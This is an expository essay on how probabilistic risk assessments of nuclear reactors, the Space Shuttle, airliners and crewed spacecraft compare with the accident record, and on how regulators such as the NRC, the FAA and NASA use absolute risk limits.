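Later accidents can show whether a result was right, and not only whether several teams of analysts agreed on it. Power reactors have had only a handful of severe accidents and the Space Shuttle had two, so the record allows a rough check on totals and an even rougher one on rankings. Even a rough check is enough to reject some claims, because they are so far from the record.

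### What an accident-free record can show

*Severe Nuclear Accidents and Learning Effects* (Rose and Sweeting, 2018) uses the Poisson formula. If core-damage accidents happen at random, at a constant rate of p per reactor-year, the chance of no accidents in n reactor-years is e^(−pn). That chance falls to 5 per cent when pn equals ln 20, or about 3, so after n reactor-years without an accident, an analyst can be 95 per cent confident that the rate is below about 3/n. The limit of one in 100 that experience had set by 1978 comes from this calculation.

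Supporting a claim of 10⁻⁵ a year in this way would take about 300,000 reactor-years without an accident. The world had accumulated roughly 15,000 reactor-years by the late 2010s, and about 440 reactors would need nearly 700 years to accumulate all 300,000. Even the invented plant's higher figure of 3.0 × 10⁻⁵ would take 100,000 reactor-years to support.

Once an accident has happened, the rule no longer applies, and analysts instead divide the number of accidents by the reactor-years and calculate an interval around the result. Rose and Sweeting find the lowest and highest expected numbers of accidents that are reasonably compatible with the number observed. For four accidents, the 95 per cent limits are 1.09 and 10.24, so the highest plausible rate is more than nine times the lowest.

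### Counting core-damage accidents

Interest in such estimates grew after March 2011, when an earthquake and tsunami led to core damage in three reactors at Japan's Fukushima Daiichi plant. Siu and colleagues list recent estimates from the accident record, ranging from about 10⁻⁴ to 2 × 10⁻³ per reactor-year. The highest comes from Thomas Cochran of the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group. It covers only boiling-water reactors with either of two types of containment and is based on three accidents, all at Fukushima.

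Cochran's 2011 estimate for power reactors of all types included 11 accidents, some of them at early or experimental reactors. Siu and colleagues took his 2012 data, left out the questionable cases and got about half his rate. In *Analysis of precursor accidents in nuclear power* (2018), Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues counted only the best-known accidents: Three Mile Island (Pennsylvania, 1979), Chernobyl (Soviet Union, 1986) and the three at Fukushima. Rose and Sweeting treated Fukushima as one accident, because the three reactors failed for the same reason, and added a 1967 accident at a British power reactor.

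| Estimate | Accidents counted | Reactor-years | Accidents per reactor-year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cochran, 2011 | 11 | 14,400 | 8 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Cochran's 2012 data | 6 | 15,400 | 4 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Wheatley and colleagues | 5 | 15,000 | 3.3 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Rose and Sweeting | 4 | 14,766 | 2.7 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Siu and colleagues, US plants only | 1 | 3,840 | about 3 × 10⁻⁴ |

The worldwide estimates differ by a factor of three, mostly because researchers disagree about what to count. The statistical uncertainty is larger. Rose and Sweeting's 95 per cent interval runs from one accident in 13,548 reactor-years to one in 1,442. For the American estimate, which is based only on Three Mile Island, the 95th percentile is more than fifty times the 5th.

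All of these figures are well above the totals from American PRAs, whose mean is 4.7 × 10⁻⁵ according to *Beware of the Assumptions*, a talk Apostolakis (2014) gave as an NRC commissioner. The worldwide figures in the table are roughly six to seventeen times that mean.

Whether bad luck could explain this gap depends on the claimed accident rate. As Wheatley and colleagues point out, a rate of 10⁻⁵ per reactor-year would mean an average of 0.15 accidents in 15,000 reactor-years and an 86 per cent chance of none. If Fukushima counts as one accident, there were three, and the chance of three or more at that rate is about one in 2,000. At 5 × 10⁻⁵ the chance is 4 per cent, and at 10⁻⁴ it is 19 per cent. The record practically rules out 10⁻⁵ as an average for all the world's reactors since the 1950s and counts against 5 × 10⁻⁵, but is compatible with 10⁻⁴.

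### Whether different plants belong in one average

Apostolakis argues that we can learn little from the worldwide average about any plant operating today. The average treats all reactors as exchangeable, meaning that they are nominally identical and work under the same rules, so an accident at one is equally informative about all the others. He gives the example of American presidents, four of whom were assassinated in 211 years. That works out to a risk of 0.019 a year, 48 times that of a firefighter, but he does not think a modern president faces that risk, because circumstances have changed.

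The order of events also matters. Suppose an astronaut is about to fly a mission, and one of the five similar missions before it failed. The average is one failure in five whether the first mission failed or the most recent one did, but the astronaut would have more reason to fly if the first had failed and the next four had gone well. Apostolakis thinks reactors are closer to the case where the first mission failed, because regulators and owners made major changes after each accident. After Three Mile Island, for example, the NRC imposed stricter requirements on relief valves, auxiliary feedwater and operator training.

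The NRC's staff made a similar argument when the owner of the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio applied to renew the plant's licence. In reply to a public comment, they disagreed that the owner should have estimated the plant's CDF from worldwide experience. They said such an estimate would not account for differences in design, procedures and regulation, or for lessons from past accidents.

Critics of nuclear power give the accident record more weight. The anti-nuclear campaign group WISE International's *Nuclear accidents and risk assessments* quotes a 2003 MIT study's advice to keep historical experience in mind because PRA's methods and data are uncertain. Wheatley and colleagues, one of whom works at a Swiss nuclear plant, also defend pooling data from different reactors. They argue that most reactors belong to the same generation, come from a few vendors and face similar dangers. They add that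 every major accident had a forerunner, which suggests that plants have enough in common for operators to learn from failures at other plants.

Differences between plants are a good reason not to assign the worldwide average to Davis-Besse, but a weaker reason to ignore the accident record when judging PRA totals as a group, because that test does not require the plants to be alike. Rose and Sweeting note that the expected number of accidents in a fleet is the sum of the expected numbers for its reactors. If fifty plants have a CDF of 10⁻⁵ per year and another fifty have 9 × 10⁻⁵, the expected number of accidents in 40 years is 0.2. Three accidents would be strong evidence that some of the totals were too low, even if nobody could tell which ones.

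A current PRA describes a plant after its owner has acted on past accidents, so those accidents cannot directly refute it. But if every accident leads to changes that make it irrelevant to current totals, no accident could ever count against them. It is fairer to compare an accident with a total that analysts published before it happened.

The Reactor Safety Study's final report put the chance of a core melt at about one in 20,000 per reactor-year. American plants had run for roughly 860 reactor-years by the end of 1979, judging by Wheatley and colleagues' figures, so the study implied about a 4 per cent chance of at least one core melt by then. At the upper end of the study's error band, which was five times higher, the chance would have been 19 per cent. The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island fits better with a higher total than the study's, though it does not refute the study's figure.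 It also supports the Lewis group's view that the error band was too narrow.

Siu and colleagues reply to critics that "PRAs do not make predictions". They compare a PRA with a probability model for two dice, in which seven is the most likely sum but comes up only one time in six. A single roll of another number would not prove the model wrong, but a long series of rolls could, and reactor-years accumulate in the same way. Siu and colleagues partly accept this point, saying that a large gap between PRA totals and the accident record should prompt practitioners to re-examine how they usually build their models.

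Apostolakis wrote in 2003 that one would expect nuclear PRAs, after decades of improvement, to give numbers consistent with operating experience. That expectation makes sense only if operating experience can also be evidence against the numbers.

### Using near misses

Analysts can get more evidence from the same reactor-years by including precursors, events that would have damaged a core if something else had also gone wrong. For example, the 2011 tsunami also flooded Fukushima Daini, a few kilometres from Daiichi, but one of its four outside power lines survived and its operators prevented core damage. Analysts who count only accidents leave this event out.

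Wheatley and colleagues assign each precursor the probability that it would have led to core damage, add up these probabilities and divide by the number of reactor-years. For example, a hundred copies of the invented plant would together lose outside power about 40 times in ten years. Each loss has a 0.0005 chance of ending in core damage, so the 40 losses add up to 0.02 expected accidents. Dividing by 1,000 reactor-years gives 2.0 × 10⁻⁵, the PRA's figure for station blackout. If both diesels instead failed during one of the 40 events and the crew restored power in time, that event alone would count for 0.2, and the estimate would rise to 2.2 × 10⁻⁴. The higher estimate would suggest that the diesels may be less reliable than the PRA assumes.

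For American plants from 1980 onwards, this method gives about 6 × 10⁻⁵ per reactor-year, close to the average PRA total. For 1969 to 1979, an NRC precursor study estimated 2.3 × 10⁻³, nearly forty times as much. About half of the 1969 to 1979 figure comes from counting Three Mile Island as a full accident in so few reactor-years. Wheatley and colleagues think this overstates the rate, since the valve that stuck open there could have closed. Even so, the decline supports the view that American plants became much safer.

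Rose and Sweeting found a smaller improvement when they looked at accidents of all sizes. In one list of 99 nuclear accidents, the rate fell from 0.01 accidents per reactor per year in 1963 to 0.004 in 2010. A shorter list from a British newspaper showed no clear improvement after the first 500 reactor-years. Neither list is complete, and the two studies measure different things. A plant could have nearly as many minor accidents as before while becoming much less likely to damage its core.

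Precursor estimates agree with PRA totals but are not a fully independent check on them, because the probability assigned to each American precursor comes from a PRA model. If the model underestimates how often emergency diesel generators fail, both results will be too low. Wheatley and colleagues also report that the NRC's models did not capture 30 per cent of the significant American precursors between 2000 and 2010.

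Estimates based on precursors can also miss rare disasters. For Japan, South Korea and India together, Wheatley and colleagues estimate a rate of 1.4 × 10⁻⁴ per reactor-year without the events connected with Fukushima. Including those events, which resulted from one tsunami, adds 12.1 × 10⁻⁴ and makes the estimate nearly ten times as high.

### Low totals in Japan after Fukushima

After the Fukushima accident, Japan began requiring plant owners to perform and publish PRAs every five years. *Why Are Japanese Nuclear Power Plants "So Safe"?* (Narukawa, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) compares the results for eleven Japanese reactors with those for American reactors of the same generation. The Japanese average is 2.5 × 10⁻⁶ core-damage accidents per reactor-year, about a tenth of the American average. Both averages cover only accidents that begin with faults inside the plant while the reactor is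 at power, and they leave out floods, so they exclude accidents like Fukushima.

Narukawa and colleagues looked in public documents for causes of the low totals. Japanese owners had installed extra emergency equipment since 2011, but an earlier assessment suggested that the most important new facility would only halve the CDF. Japanese failure rates for diesels and pumps were often lower than American ones, sometimes by a factor of about ten. The researchers did not have the models, so they could not calculate how much each difference contributed. They still concluded that nobody should read the low totals as direct measures of safety.

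Operating experience cannot support Japan's average any time soon. By the 3/n rule, that would take about 1.2 million reactor-years without an accident of this kind.

### Three Mile Island and the 1975 ranking

The accident at Three Mile Island Unit 2 on 28 March 1979 was the first serious test of the ranking in the Reactor Safety Study. The pumps that supplied feedwater stopped. A relief valve correctly opened to reduce the pressure but then failed to close, and cooling water escaped for more than two hours. The operators misread the state of the reactor and cut back the emergency water supply, and about half the core melted.

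The study had named transients, small pipe breaks and human errors as important contributors to risk. In the accident, the loss of feedwater was a transient, the open valve leaked like a small broken pipe, and operator errors made the leak much more dangerous. Six months before the accident, Lewis and colleagues had criticised the NRC for neglecting these contributors. Wellock, the NRC's historian, credits the study with "prophetically identifying key safety weaknesses" behind the accident.

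The study deserves credit because its ranking came before the accident and contradicted what Siu and colleagues describe as the prevailing view, that large pipe breaks mattered most. The ranking was also accurate about something the total could not show, since an engineer who knew only that a core melt was expected once in 20,000 reactor-years would have had no reason to look at relief valves.

But one accident is limited evidence for a ranking with such broad categories. Suppose the study had given transients, small breaks and human errors 80 per cent of the risk, and someone who worried mainly about large pipes had given them 20 per cent. The accident would then favour the study's view by only four to one. Human error also plays some part in most accidents, so predicting its involvement is fairly safe.

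The accident also combined sequences that a PRA lists separately. At the invented plant, a loss of feedwater has a frequency of 0.4 × 10⁻⁵ and a small pipe break has a frequency of 0.6 × 10⁻⁵. Three Mile Island began as the first and turned into something like the second, so it would not show which of them belonged higher on the list. The study had included the right category of accident but did not model it well. The operators made the accident worse by taking a wrong action rather than by failing to act, and Apostolakis still considered mistakes of this kind poorly handled in 2003.

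Quantification was not the only way to reach the insight. According to Wellock, General Electric had already argued in the 1960s that the regulator's standard accidents overlooked small mishaps that could become serious. That qualitative judgement held up, although the company's estimate of one in 400 trillion for a failed shutdown was very wrong.

The study's ranking did worse with earthquakes, which it had treated as a negligible part of the risk. Lewis and colleagues doubted this treatment in 1978. At Fukushima, an earthquake cut off outside power and the tsunami that followed disabled most of the backup supply. The accident shows the danger of applying one plant's ranking to another. It does not prove that the study ranked earthquakes wrongly for the two American plants it examined, since neither was exposed to the same threat.

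Later PRAs corrected much of this before 2011. Assessments of the Zion and Indian Point plants in the early 1980s found that fires and earthquakes could be important, and other studies emphasised station blackout. Siu and colleagues therefore stress that the largest contributors differ from plant to plant. They also acknowledge that methods for some outside hazards, including tsunamis, are less developed than those for faults inside the plant.

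### What the nuclear industry did with its rankings

The study's ranking had pointed towards the kind of accident that happened at Three Mile Island, but the NRC drew on the study's insights in its regulations only after that accident.

Owners later acted on rankings without waiting for an accident. A 2001 paper by EPRI, the utilities' research body, gives several examples. Markley (2001) forwarded the paper to the NRC's advisory committee in *Nuclear Energy Institute Letter Concerning the Electric Power Research Institute Paper*. By then, PRAs of individual plants had confirmed that common disturbances posed more risk than large pipe breaks.

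One weak point was the seals on the pumps that circulate water through the reactor. The reactor can shut down safely without these pumps, but their seals can leak water from the reactor if they lose cooling. Owners responded by changing procedures or adding other ways to cool the seals, some of which work without the plant's power supply.

EPRI reported that the average calculated CDF from internal faults fell by nearly a factor of three between 1992 and 2000. Over the same period, the number of automatic shutdowns per plant fell more than fourfold, and the rate of events the NRC considered significant fell about tenfold. The shutdown and event figures are better evidence of improvement than the CDF figure because they are counts of actual events rather than model outputs. They don't show how much of the improvement came from PRA, because owners were also trying to keep their plants running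 more of the time. In his covering memo, Markley noted that the paper appeared to promote a direct link between risk information and better performance.

### Shuttle totals and the flight record

The Space Shuttle flew often enough for its record to distinguish between very different estimates of total risk. It made 135 flights between 1981 and 2011 and had two fatal losses, Challenger in 1986 and Columbia in 2003, or one loss in about 68 flights. The method that Rose and Sweeting use for reactors gives a 95 per cent interval from about one in 560 to one in 19.

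Some old studies apparently put the chance of losing a Shuttle as low as one in 100,000 flights. Apostolakis contrasts this figure with those from an early PRA, whose analysts were 90 per cent confident that the chance lay between one in 230 and one in 76.

| Estimated chance of loss per flight | Expected losses in 135 flights | Chance of two or more losses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.00135 | about 1 in 1.1 million |
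| 1 in 230 | 0.6 | 12% |
| 1 in 76 | 1.8 | 53% |

The shuttle's flight record effectively rules out a loss rate of one in 100,000 flights. Flight experience before the Challenger accident could not have supported that figure either. Challenger was lost on the 25th shuttle flight, and by the 3/n rule, the 24 successful flights before it ruled out only loss rates above about one in eight.

The PRA's range fits much better, but the table somewhat overstates the agreement because the analysts worked after Challenger and knew that a Shuttle could fail. A stricter comparison leaves out the first 25 flights. The remaining 110 had one loss, and the PRA's range implies between 0.5 and 1.4 losses. The agreement is still good, but one loss in 110 flights is compatible with any rate from about one in 4,300 to one in 20. The record also pools flights from three decades in which NASA made many changes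 to the Shuttle, so it has a milder version of the problem that Apostolakis sees in worldwide reactor statistics.

In this case, a PRA's total was of the right order of magnitude, while a more optimistic total was wrong by a factor of at least several hundred. Apostolakis doubts that the older studies had the peer review that modern assessments receive. He adds that the PRA had no formal review either, so review alone cannot explain why it was more accurate.

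He thinks what NASA did with the numbers matters more, and in 2003 he said it had done "very little, if anything". NASA had no guidelines for acceptable risk, and it kept its traditional safety requirements whatever the estimates showed. It adopted numerical crew-safety requirements for the spacecraft that followed the Shuttle.

### Power units and heat tiles

An early PRA of the orbiter's auxiliary power units, which drove the hydraulics for its control surfaces, produced a ranking that looks more useful than any of the totals. Engineers had already listed 313 ways the units could fail and, using deliberately cautious criteria, put 106 of them on a critical items list. According to Apostolakis, 20 scenarios in the PRA accounted for 99 per cent of the estimated chance that the units would cause the loss of the crew or vehicle. Two of the 20 were not on the critical items list.

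The list therefore included 88 items that hardly mattered and omitted two important ones. A manager with limited time would have done better to start with the PRA's leading 20 scenarios. This conclusion doesn't depend on very accurate numbers. If the analysts had underestimated every minor scenario tenfold, those 20 would still have accounted for about 91 per cent of the risk. The conclusion would be weaker if a few of the minor scenarios were thousands of times more likely than estimated, or if the analysts had missed an important scenario.

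The power units caused neither of the two losses, so the flight record neither confirms nor refutes this ranking. The ranking was useful because it showed what the older, unquantified method had missed. Apostolakis does not mention NASA changing the units because of it. He does describe how engineers used a similar finding at the Tooele chemical weapons incinerator in Utah. A PRA showed that the largest risk to workers was vapour from the chemical agents building up and igniting in an airlock that fed a furnace. The plant was still under construction, so the engineers added a vent to the airlock and limited how long items could stay inside.

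The Columbia accident is a more direct test of a different ranking. In *Risk Management for the Tiles of the Space Shuttle* (1994), Elisabeth Paté-Cornell and Paul Fischbeck ranked the orbiter's heat-resistant tiles by how much each contributed to the chance of losing the vehicle. They found that a small share of the tiles accounted for most of the risk, and they warned that insulation could come off the external tank during launch and damage the tiles.

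In January 2003 a piece of foam insulation came off the tank and struck Columbia. It broke a carbon panel on the front edge of the left wing, and hot gas entered through the hole when the orbiter returned to Earth. The ranking covered only tiles, so it did not include this panel. Using the study only to decide which tiles to inspect would not have prevented the accident, but improving the tank's insulation might have.

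## Where absolute numbers decide: reactors, aircraft and crewed spacecraft

NASA could use the ranking of heat tiles to work out which tiles to protect first, but not whether the Shuttle was safe enough to fly. Anyone who licenses a reactor, certifies an airliner or approves a launch has to judge the total risk. Regulators have often used calculated figures for this, even though they knew how unreliable those figures can be.

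An owner also can't tell from a ranking when to stop spending. After the owner of the invented plant replaces a diesel, station blackout still ranks first, at 0.8 × 10⁻⁵ a year. If the owner then halves that frequency, the small pipe break ranks first. Some sequence will rank first even if the total falls to one accident in a billion years. To know when to stop, the owner needs an absolute figure, either a limit on the total or a price for each further reduction.

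### The NRC's safety goals

In 1979, the NRC's commissioners told their staff not to use the Reactor Safety Study's absolute risk values uncritically. In 1986, they adopted a policy on how much accident risk is acceptable. They wanted people near a plant to bear no significant additional risk, and the risk to society to be comparable to or lower than that of other ways of generating electricity.

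The commissioners then attached numbers to these goals. According to EPRI's *Insights on Risk Margins at Nuclear Power Plants* (2018), reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1 per cent to the risks that Americans already face. The average American has a chance of about 5 × 10⁻⁴ a year of dying in an accident, so the objective for someone living within a mile of a plant is 5 × 10⁻⁷ a year. The chance of dying of cancer is about 2 × 10⁻³ a year, so the objective for someone living within ten miles is 2 × 10⁻⁶ a year.

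The NRC's *Level 3 PRA Project* web page explains that only a Level 3 PRA can estimate these health risks, because the estimate has to track the released radioactivity and account for weather, evacuation and population. The NRC therefore adopted two working limits that need less analysis. It uses a CDF of 10⁻⁴ per reactor-year for the cancer objective and a large early release frequency (LERF) of 10⁻⁵ per reactor-year for the early-death objective. LERF is how often an accident releases a large amount of radioactivity before people nearby can leave.

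EPRI argues that the risk from a plant at these limits would still be far below the health objectives. For a plant with a LERF of exactly 10⁻⁵, the margin depends on the chance that a large early release kills a particular person living nearby. The NRC put this chance at about 0.03 in an analysis that drew on 1980s studies of the Surry plant in Virginia. That gives a risk of 3 × 10⁻⁷ a year, only 1.7 times below the objective. A later NRC study put the chance at 1.5 × 10⁻⁶ for the most serious releases at one plant, from which EPRI calculates a margin of more than 20,000. That study found that a release is very unlikely to be both large enough to kill quickly and early enough to reach people before they evacuate. For cancer, EPRI calculates a margin of 70 to 300 at a plant whose CDF is 10⁻⁴.

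EPRI's members own nuclear plants, and EPRI acknowledges that its figures come from particular plants and scenarios. A margin that grows from 1.7 to more than 20,000 when analysts revise one input is very uncertain. But if the cancer margin is even roughly right, a CDF estimate could be badly wrong without the plant exceeding the objective. At about 3 × 10⁻⁴ accidents a year, the rate several researchers derived from the worldwide record, the cancer risk would still be about one-twentieth of the objective under EPRI's most cautious assumption.

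The health objectives cover only deaths. The NRC has acknowledged that its safety goals do not address environmental considerations, so a plant could meet both objectives and still have a substantial chance of an accident that contaminates land and forces towns to evacuate, as the Fukushima accident did.

The goals were never a regulation, but they shaped the NRC's later guidance on when to relax old requirements or impose new ones.

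### Regulatory Guide 1.174

An owner who wants to change a plant's licence can use PRA to argue that the change adds little risk. The NRC's staff judge such requests under Regulatory Guide 1.174, *An Approach for Using Probabilistic Risk Assessment in Risk-Informed Decisions* (third and current revision, 2018). They look mainly at the change in CDF, and also at the total CDF if the change is large enough.

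| Calculated change in CDF per reactor-year | How the NRC treats the request |
|---|---|
| Decrease | It passes the CDF test |
| Increase below 10⁻⁶ | The NRC considers it without requiring a calculation of the total CDF |
| Increase from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | The NRC considers it only if the owner can reasonably show that the total CDF is below 10⁻⁴ |
| Increase above 10⁻⁵ | The NRC does not normally consider it |

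The request must also pass the same test for LERF, with every limit ten times lower. Even if the increase is very small, the staff want the owner to look for ways to reduce risk when there are signs that the total CDF is considerably above 10⁻⁴.

Suppose the owner of the invented plant, which still has its original diesels, asks to keep them out of service longer for maintenance. The change would raise the probability that both are unavailable from 0.0025 to 0.003, and the frequency of the blackout sequence from 2.0 × 10⁻⁵ to 2.4 × 10⁻⁵ a year. The second column of the table shows the results as calculated, and the third shows what they would be if the true value of every frequency were five times the PRA's figure.

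| Result after the change | As calculated | With every frequency five times higher |
|---|---|---|
| Increase in CDF | 4 × 10⁻⁶ | 2 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Total CDF | 3.4 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.7 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Share and rank of station blackout | 71%, first | 71%, first |
| Ratio of the new total to the old | 1.13 | 1.13 |
| Outcome under the guide | The NRC can accept it | The NRC would not normally consider it |

The decision has changed even though every relative result is the same. The upper limit is 2.5 times the calculated increase, so the decision would change again if the calculated frequencies were too low by more than that factor. If the calculated figures are means and one lognormal error multiplies all of them, the chance of this is about 4 per cent for an error factor of 3 and 9 per cent for an error factor of 10. A regulator could therefore accept this request with fair confidence even if the total is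 very uncertain, provided that the analysts have recognised the main uncertainties.

Like the overlooked fire in the earlier example, missing accident sequences unrelated to the diesels would leave the increase unchanged. They would matter only if they pushed the total above 10⁻⁴, which would take a combined frequency of 6.6 × 10⁻⁵, about twice that of everything in the model.

The NRC's staff describe the limits between the regions as "intentionally blurry" and say that nobody can tell from the numbers alone which region a request belongs in. An increase of 0.9 × 10⁻⁵ gets closer scrutiny than one of 0.2 × 10⁻⁵, because a small error could put it over the limit. The limits are firmer for owners who have permission to approve certain changes themselves. If the calculated risk exceeds a limit, they cannot approve the change and must send it to the NRC with further evidence.

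The staff also warn that combining results for different hazards is risky because the results may not be equally realistic. They are more concerned about importance measures than about the mean totals. In the earlier example, an inflated fire estimate distorted the importance measures.

### How long a repair may take

Some American plants use risk calculations to decide how long equipment may stay out of service while the reactor runs. The traditional limits are fixed periods, which engineers chose mostly by judgement. *Review of PRA in Regulated Power Reactor Applications* (Kee and Johnson, 2016) describes a replacement that one site with two reactors had used since 2007. Its operators add up the extra probability of core damage from the moment the first item goes out of service. They must restore the equipment or shut the reactor down before the sum reaches a limit, and in any case within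 30 days.

At the invented plant, taking one diesel out of service raises the CDF about sixfold, to 1.8 × 10⁻⁴ a year. If the limit on the added probability of core damage were 10⁻⁵, the crew would have 24 days to finish the repair. If every estimated frequency were five times too low, the correct limit would be about five days. The crew couldn't work out this limit from the diesel's rank.

Kee and Johnson found that the method had only limited benefits for owners. It would have avoided just two of the forced shutdowns they identified since 2006, because most of the others involved leaks that the method does not cover. They estimate that maintaining a PRA for a two-reactor site costs about $1 million a year.

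Kee and Johnson also offer a plausible explanation of why the NRC accepts calculated limits in some areas but not others. The old repair times rested on judgement, so a calculation was an improvement. For design questions, the NRC already had established tests and standards, and it was more interested in the accident scenarios that a PRA might uncover than in their frequencies. One design question was whether debris from a broken pipe could block the flow of cooling water. When Kee and Johnson wrote, the industry had spent many years trying to resolve this question with risk assessments, and no plant had succeeded.

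### Whether a new requirement is worth its cost

Under the backfit rule, the NRC normally has to show that the safety benefit of a new requirement on existing plants justifies the cost. The NRC does not consider cost if a plant needs the requirement to provide adequate protection, the minimum level of safety that the law demands. According to *Nuclear Reactor Risk*, a 2018 NRC background paper, the agency used PRA to formulate the backfit rule, as well as rules on reactors that fail to shut down in an emergency and on reactor vessels that could crack when cold water suddenly enters them.

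The calculation needs an absolute change in risk. Replacing one of the invented plant's diesels lowers the CDF by 1.2 × 10⁻⁵ a year. If a core-damage accident would cost $10 billion, the replacement saves an average of $120,000 a year, or $3.6 million over 30 years without discounting. A regulator could not justify requiring a $10 million diesel on that basis. If every frequency is five times higher, the saving is $18 million and the requirement is justified. The diesels rank first in both cases, so they are the natural place to spend money, but the ranking cannot show whether a replacement is worth $10 million.

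An expected cost can also hide how severe an accident would be. An NRC working group warned in 1994 that multiplying frequency by consequence and adding up the products gives a simple message that can mislead. A $1 billion accident that happens once in 10,000 years has the same expected annual cost as a $100 billion accident that happens once in a million years. A government might reasonably pay more to prevent the second, because it could overwhelm the government's ability to respond.

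### The dispute over Part 53

In all these uses, the total is one consideration among several. The NRC came close to making it a legal requirement when it wrote Part 53, a new set of licensing rules that Congress had ordered in 2019 for reactors that differ from today's water-cooled plants. The usual working limits do not transfer easily to the new designs, since a reactor with liquid fuel, for example, has no solid core to melt. But the health objectives apply to any reactor because they concern the people outside it.

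The NRC's staff therefore proposed requiring every applicant to show that its plant met the health objectives. This requirement was in staff drafts from 2020 and in the version the commissioners received in March 2023 (White, 2024, *Comprehensive Risk Metrics for Nuclear Reactor Regulation*). The commissioners rejected the requirement and told the staff to let each applicant propose its own measure of overall risk, which could be the health objectives, CDF, LERF or something new.

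White works for the Nuclear Innovation Alliance, which promotes advanced reactors and had asked the staff to drop the requirement. He argues that it would in effect have forced every applicant to produce a detailed PRA, even if a simpler analysis could have shown that the reactor was safe. He supports a measure of overall risk but thinks the NRC would still need other limits to establish adequate protection, such as those on radiation doses to workers and the public.

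The proposal drew 915 separate comments, according to the NRC (2026). The American Nuclear Society's *NRC unveils Part 53 final rule* reports that officials told reporters they had changed a provision on health objectives in response. The final rule appeared in the Federal Register on 30 March 2026. It took effect on 29 April, according to Hogan Lovells' *NRC finalizes new licensing framework for advanced reactors*. Applicants can still choose the older rules.

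The final rule combines two kinds of limit. For the accidents that a plant's designers must plan for, it caps the radiation dose at the site's edge at 25 rem over two hours, according to Morgan Lewis' *NRC Launches Fresh Licensing Framework for New Reactors* (2026). Applicants can meet this absolute limit without estimating how often the accident happens. For other events, they must use comprehensive risk measures to show an appropriate level of safety. Applicants propose both the measures and the targets, and the NRC does not regard the targets as a "real-time requirement", according to K&L Gates' *Navigating Nuclear* (2026).

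The commissioners thus kept the total risk figure but gave up a common limit for it. If two applicants choose different measures, nobody will be able to compare their plants' totals directly, and the NRC will have to judge each target as well as the analysis behind it. PRA matters more under Part 53 than under the older rules. K&L Gates describes it as central to classifying equipment and planning for emergencies and security. Yet new designs have little or no operating record, so analysts will have to rely more on judgement when choosing inputs.

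### One in a billion flight hours

Aviation regulators use a much stricter number. In the United States and Europe, a catastrophic failure condition, one that would normally destroy the aircraft and kill many people, must be "extremely improbable". The Federal Aviation Administration and its European counterpart interpret this as an average probability of about 10⁻⁹ or less per flight hour.

Airliners had historically suffered about one serious accident per million flight hours, and system failures caused about a tenth of these. Regulators wanted new designs to do no worse, so they allowed at most one accident from system failures per ten million flight hours. They assumed that an aircraft might have about a hundred potentially catastrophic failure conditions and divided the limit equally among them, which gave each a target of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour. If a complicated aircraft has a thousand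 such conditions, the total could be ten times too high even if each one meets its target.

No test programme can confirm a failure probability as low as 10⁻⁹ per flight hour. By the 3/n rule, that would take three billion flight hours without the failure, which a fleet of 1,000 airliners, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would need 1,000 years to complete. Engineers instead measure how often individual parts fail and combine the results in fault trees. Suppose either of two control channels can fly the aircraft, and each fails with a probability of 3 × 10⁻⁵ in a one-hour flight. If they fail independently, the probability of losing both is 9 × 10⁻¹⁰, which meets the target. If 1 per cent of the failures affect both channels at once, the probability rises to about 3 × 10⁻⁷, some 300 times the target.

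The result therefore depends mostly on whether the channels are independent, which is difficult to establish for software because identical copies contain identical mistakes. Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA argued in 1993 that nobody could demonstrate such low failure rates for software by testing, and that running several different versions would not solve the problem without an unproven assumption of independence. Regulators require a stricter development process for software whose failure would do more harm, instead of asking manufacturers to put a probability on software errors.

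The target also protects passengers only if engineers recognise which failures are catastrophic. Boeing rated an unintended activation of the 737 MAX's MCAS flight-control software in normal flight as "major", two classes below catastrophic, because it assumed that pilots would respond correctly within seconds. The 10⁻⁹ target therefore did not apply. A false reading from a single sensor triggered the software in October 2018 and again in March 2019, and the two crashes killed 346 people.

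### Loss-of-crew limits

NASA sets limits on the calculated chance that a mission will kill or permanently disable a crew member. For the Commercial Crew Program, in which SpaceX and Boeing built spacecraft to carry astronauts to the International Space Station, the limit was 1 in 270 for a 210-day mission. Shortly before SpaceX's first crewed flight in May 2020, NASA put the risk for the company's capsule at 1 in 276.

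The capsule's estimated risk was thus about 2 per cent below the limit, a margin far smaller than the uncertainty in such estimates. The US Government Accountability Office had reported in 2018 that the programme lacked a consistent way of calculating the figure, and a different method could easily have moved the result by more than 2 per cent. Flight experience will not settle the matter soon, since it would take about 800 missions without a loss to support a risk of 1 in 270. If the analysis was competent, the figure is good evidence that the risk was below 1 in 10, but it does little to show that the risk was below the limit.

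NASA did not rely on such a limit in 2024, when several thrusters failed on Boeing's Starliner capsule as it carried its first crew to the space station. In August, managers decided to bring the capsule back empty because they could not predict well enough how the thrusters would behave on the return. It landed safely, but that is only weak evidence that they were wrong, since a capsule with a 1 in 20 chance of disaster would also land safely 95 per cent of the time.

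NASA accepts a much higher risk for the Artemis programme, which aims to return astronauts to the Moon. Its inspector general reported in March 2026 that the limit on the risk of a fatal accident during a landing mission was 1 in 30 overall, including 1 in 40 for operations at the Moon. Five missions at the overall limit would have a 16 per cent chance of at least one fatal accident. Congress and the astronauts need a figure like this to decide whether the programme is worth the danger.

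At a briefing that month, NASA managers nevertheless declined to give reporters a probability for Artemis II, the programme's first crewed flight. They had some reason for caution, because the rocket and capsule had flown together only once, in 2022. But without a figure, outsiders could not tell how the risk compared with the agency's limits.

### What regulators require besides the number

A regulator who knows that total risk estimates are uncertain can set the limit lower than it needs to be. The NRC considered in principle a more generous policy for licence changes, which would have let owners drop any measure not needed for adequate protection if it cost too much or did little to reduce risk. It chose to allow only small increases in risk, partly because of uncertainty and partly because new safety problems keep emerging even in a mature industry.

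Spacecraft need an even larger allowance, since engineers have had less time to find the faults in a new design. NASA later calculated that the earliest Shuttle flights carried a risk of roughly 1 in 10, far worse than managers had believed. Allan Benjamin, Homayoon Dezfuli and Chris Everett proposed in 2015 that analysts leave a margin for unknown and underappreciated risks when they compare a calculated total with a limit. If those risks were as large as the calculated ones, the SpaceX capsule's risk would rise from 1 in 276 to 1 in 138, and the capsule would have failed to meet the limit.

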